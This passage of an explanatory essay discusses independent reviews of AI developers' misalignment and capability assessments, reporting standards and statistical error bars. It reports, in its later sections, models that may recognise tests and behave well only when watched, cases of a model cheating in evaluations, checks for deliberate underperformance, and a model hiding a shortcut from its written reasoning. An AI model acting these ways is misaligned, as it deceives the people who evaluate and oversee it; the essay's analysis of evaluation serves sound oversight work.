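In its August report, Anthropic rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

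These two conclusions are compatible because low risk can be the most likely explanation of the evidence even when the evidence is too weak to rule out a higher risk. Similarly, a police test with no false alerts can suggest a low false-alert rate without proving it. The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They agreed with the rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards or training. That reason will get weaker as models improve, so the July verdict can't be assumed to hold for the next model.

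Such reviews vary in independence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote. It redacted nothing and asked for minor changes, which did not alter the conclusions. METR tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought, though without certainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR (2026) reports that it was not paid for this work and that Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

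METR had much more access for a third assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But the reviewers disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The greater access therefore helped readers less than it helped the reviewers, because readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see.

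METR's access did produce a disagreement that outsiders could hardly have found. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Whether a threshold has been crossed therefore doesn't by itself establish whether a model is dangerous today.

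### Reporting standards and error bars

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, starting with those in chemistry and biology. It calls for developers to explain what their tests measure, how they ran them and how the results influenced their decisions. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November mentions STREAM alongside AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations.

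Developers and testers already disclose some of this, though unevenly. Anthropic describes its biology tests and says it is uncertain about the verdicts. For hacking, Epoch AI had to read several scores off published charts and couldn't confirm further details of a private test run by the security company XBOW. AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack in three of ten attempts, but not how far it got on average, so Epoch AI couldn't include the result. Three successes in ten are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. A reporting standard could prevent gaps like these, but they don't breach STREAM, because its first version doesn't cover hacking.

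In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that testers should treat evaluations as experiments and report their statistical uncertainty. He also recommended allowing for related questions. Repeated attempts at the same task cause a similar problem. Suppose a model tries 50 tasks six times each and succeeds in half of the 300 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. But if the model always succeeds at a third of the tasks, always fails at a third and succeeds about half the time on the rest, as GPT-5 roughly did, the margin is about 12 points. More attempts can't make up for too few tasks, just as repeated walks in the police trials couldn't make up for too few volunteers.

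Some developers follow this advice for individual scores, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for some of the refusal rates in the previous section. It is harder to apply to verdicts on capability thresholds, because much of the uncertainty is about whether the tasks resemble the real danger. A margin of error doesn't measure that, so a narrow one around a score on the wrong task would make the verdict look more scientific than it is.

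### Where the comparison with face recognition fails

Unlike face recognition software, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. In listing the limitations of its misalignment assessment, Anthropic says that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and may have stronger hidden abilities. Running more tests would narrow the error bars, but wouldn't expose a model that behaved well only during tests.

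According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August, an AI system's review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose in METR's tests. The review also caught many cases of cheating, which would have made the model look more capable than it was. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions made METR more confident in the results. But reviewing a model's reasoning works only if its plans appear there, and Google's training accident showed that models can stop mentioning a shortcut while still taking it.

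Weak prompting causes a different error. The National Physical Laboratory could replay its video at every threshold of interest, but nobody can try every instruction, tool and amount of computing power that might help an AI model. A failed test therefore shows only that the model didn't succeed in that set-up. METR tries to reduce this problem by adjusting the set-up on a small group of practice tasks before running about 1,000 attempts on the main ones. In the biology trial, 40% of the people given AI never uploaded a picture for it to analyse, though those who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. The trial's results are a fair guide to what beginners do with AI, but not to the most anyone could do with it.

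Police also have thousands of alerts to count, while the worst harms from AI are rare or haven't happened, so past experience is very little help in estimating their likelihood. If three years passed without an AI-assisted epidemic, the count alone would still be compatible with a yearly chance of up to 63%, by the same reasoning as for zero false alerts. The real chance may be tiny, but concluding that requires knowing how hard each step is. Nobody knows how many people would try, so there is also no equivalent of the base rate. A police force can raise its match threshold after too many wrongful stops, but a developer that waited for one of these harms to reveal an error would be acting too late. That is a good reason to add safeguards while a verdict is still uncertain, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

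As with safeguards, publishing every detail of a biology test could help attackers, whereas a police force would lose little by disclosing its match threshold and false alerts. The case for secrecy is less clear when the information mainly concerns the pace of AI research. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding this information may make everyone safer by slowing a race between developers, but it also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. METR's agreement with Anthropic did at least allow METR to disclose that redactions had been made and whether any of its findings depended on them.
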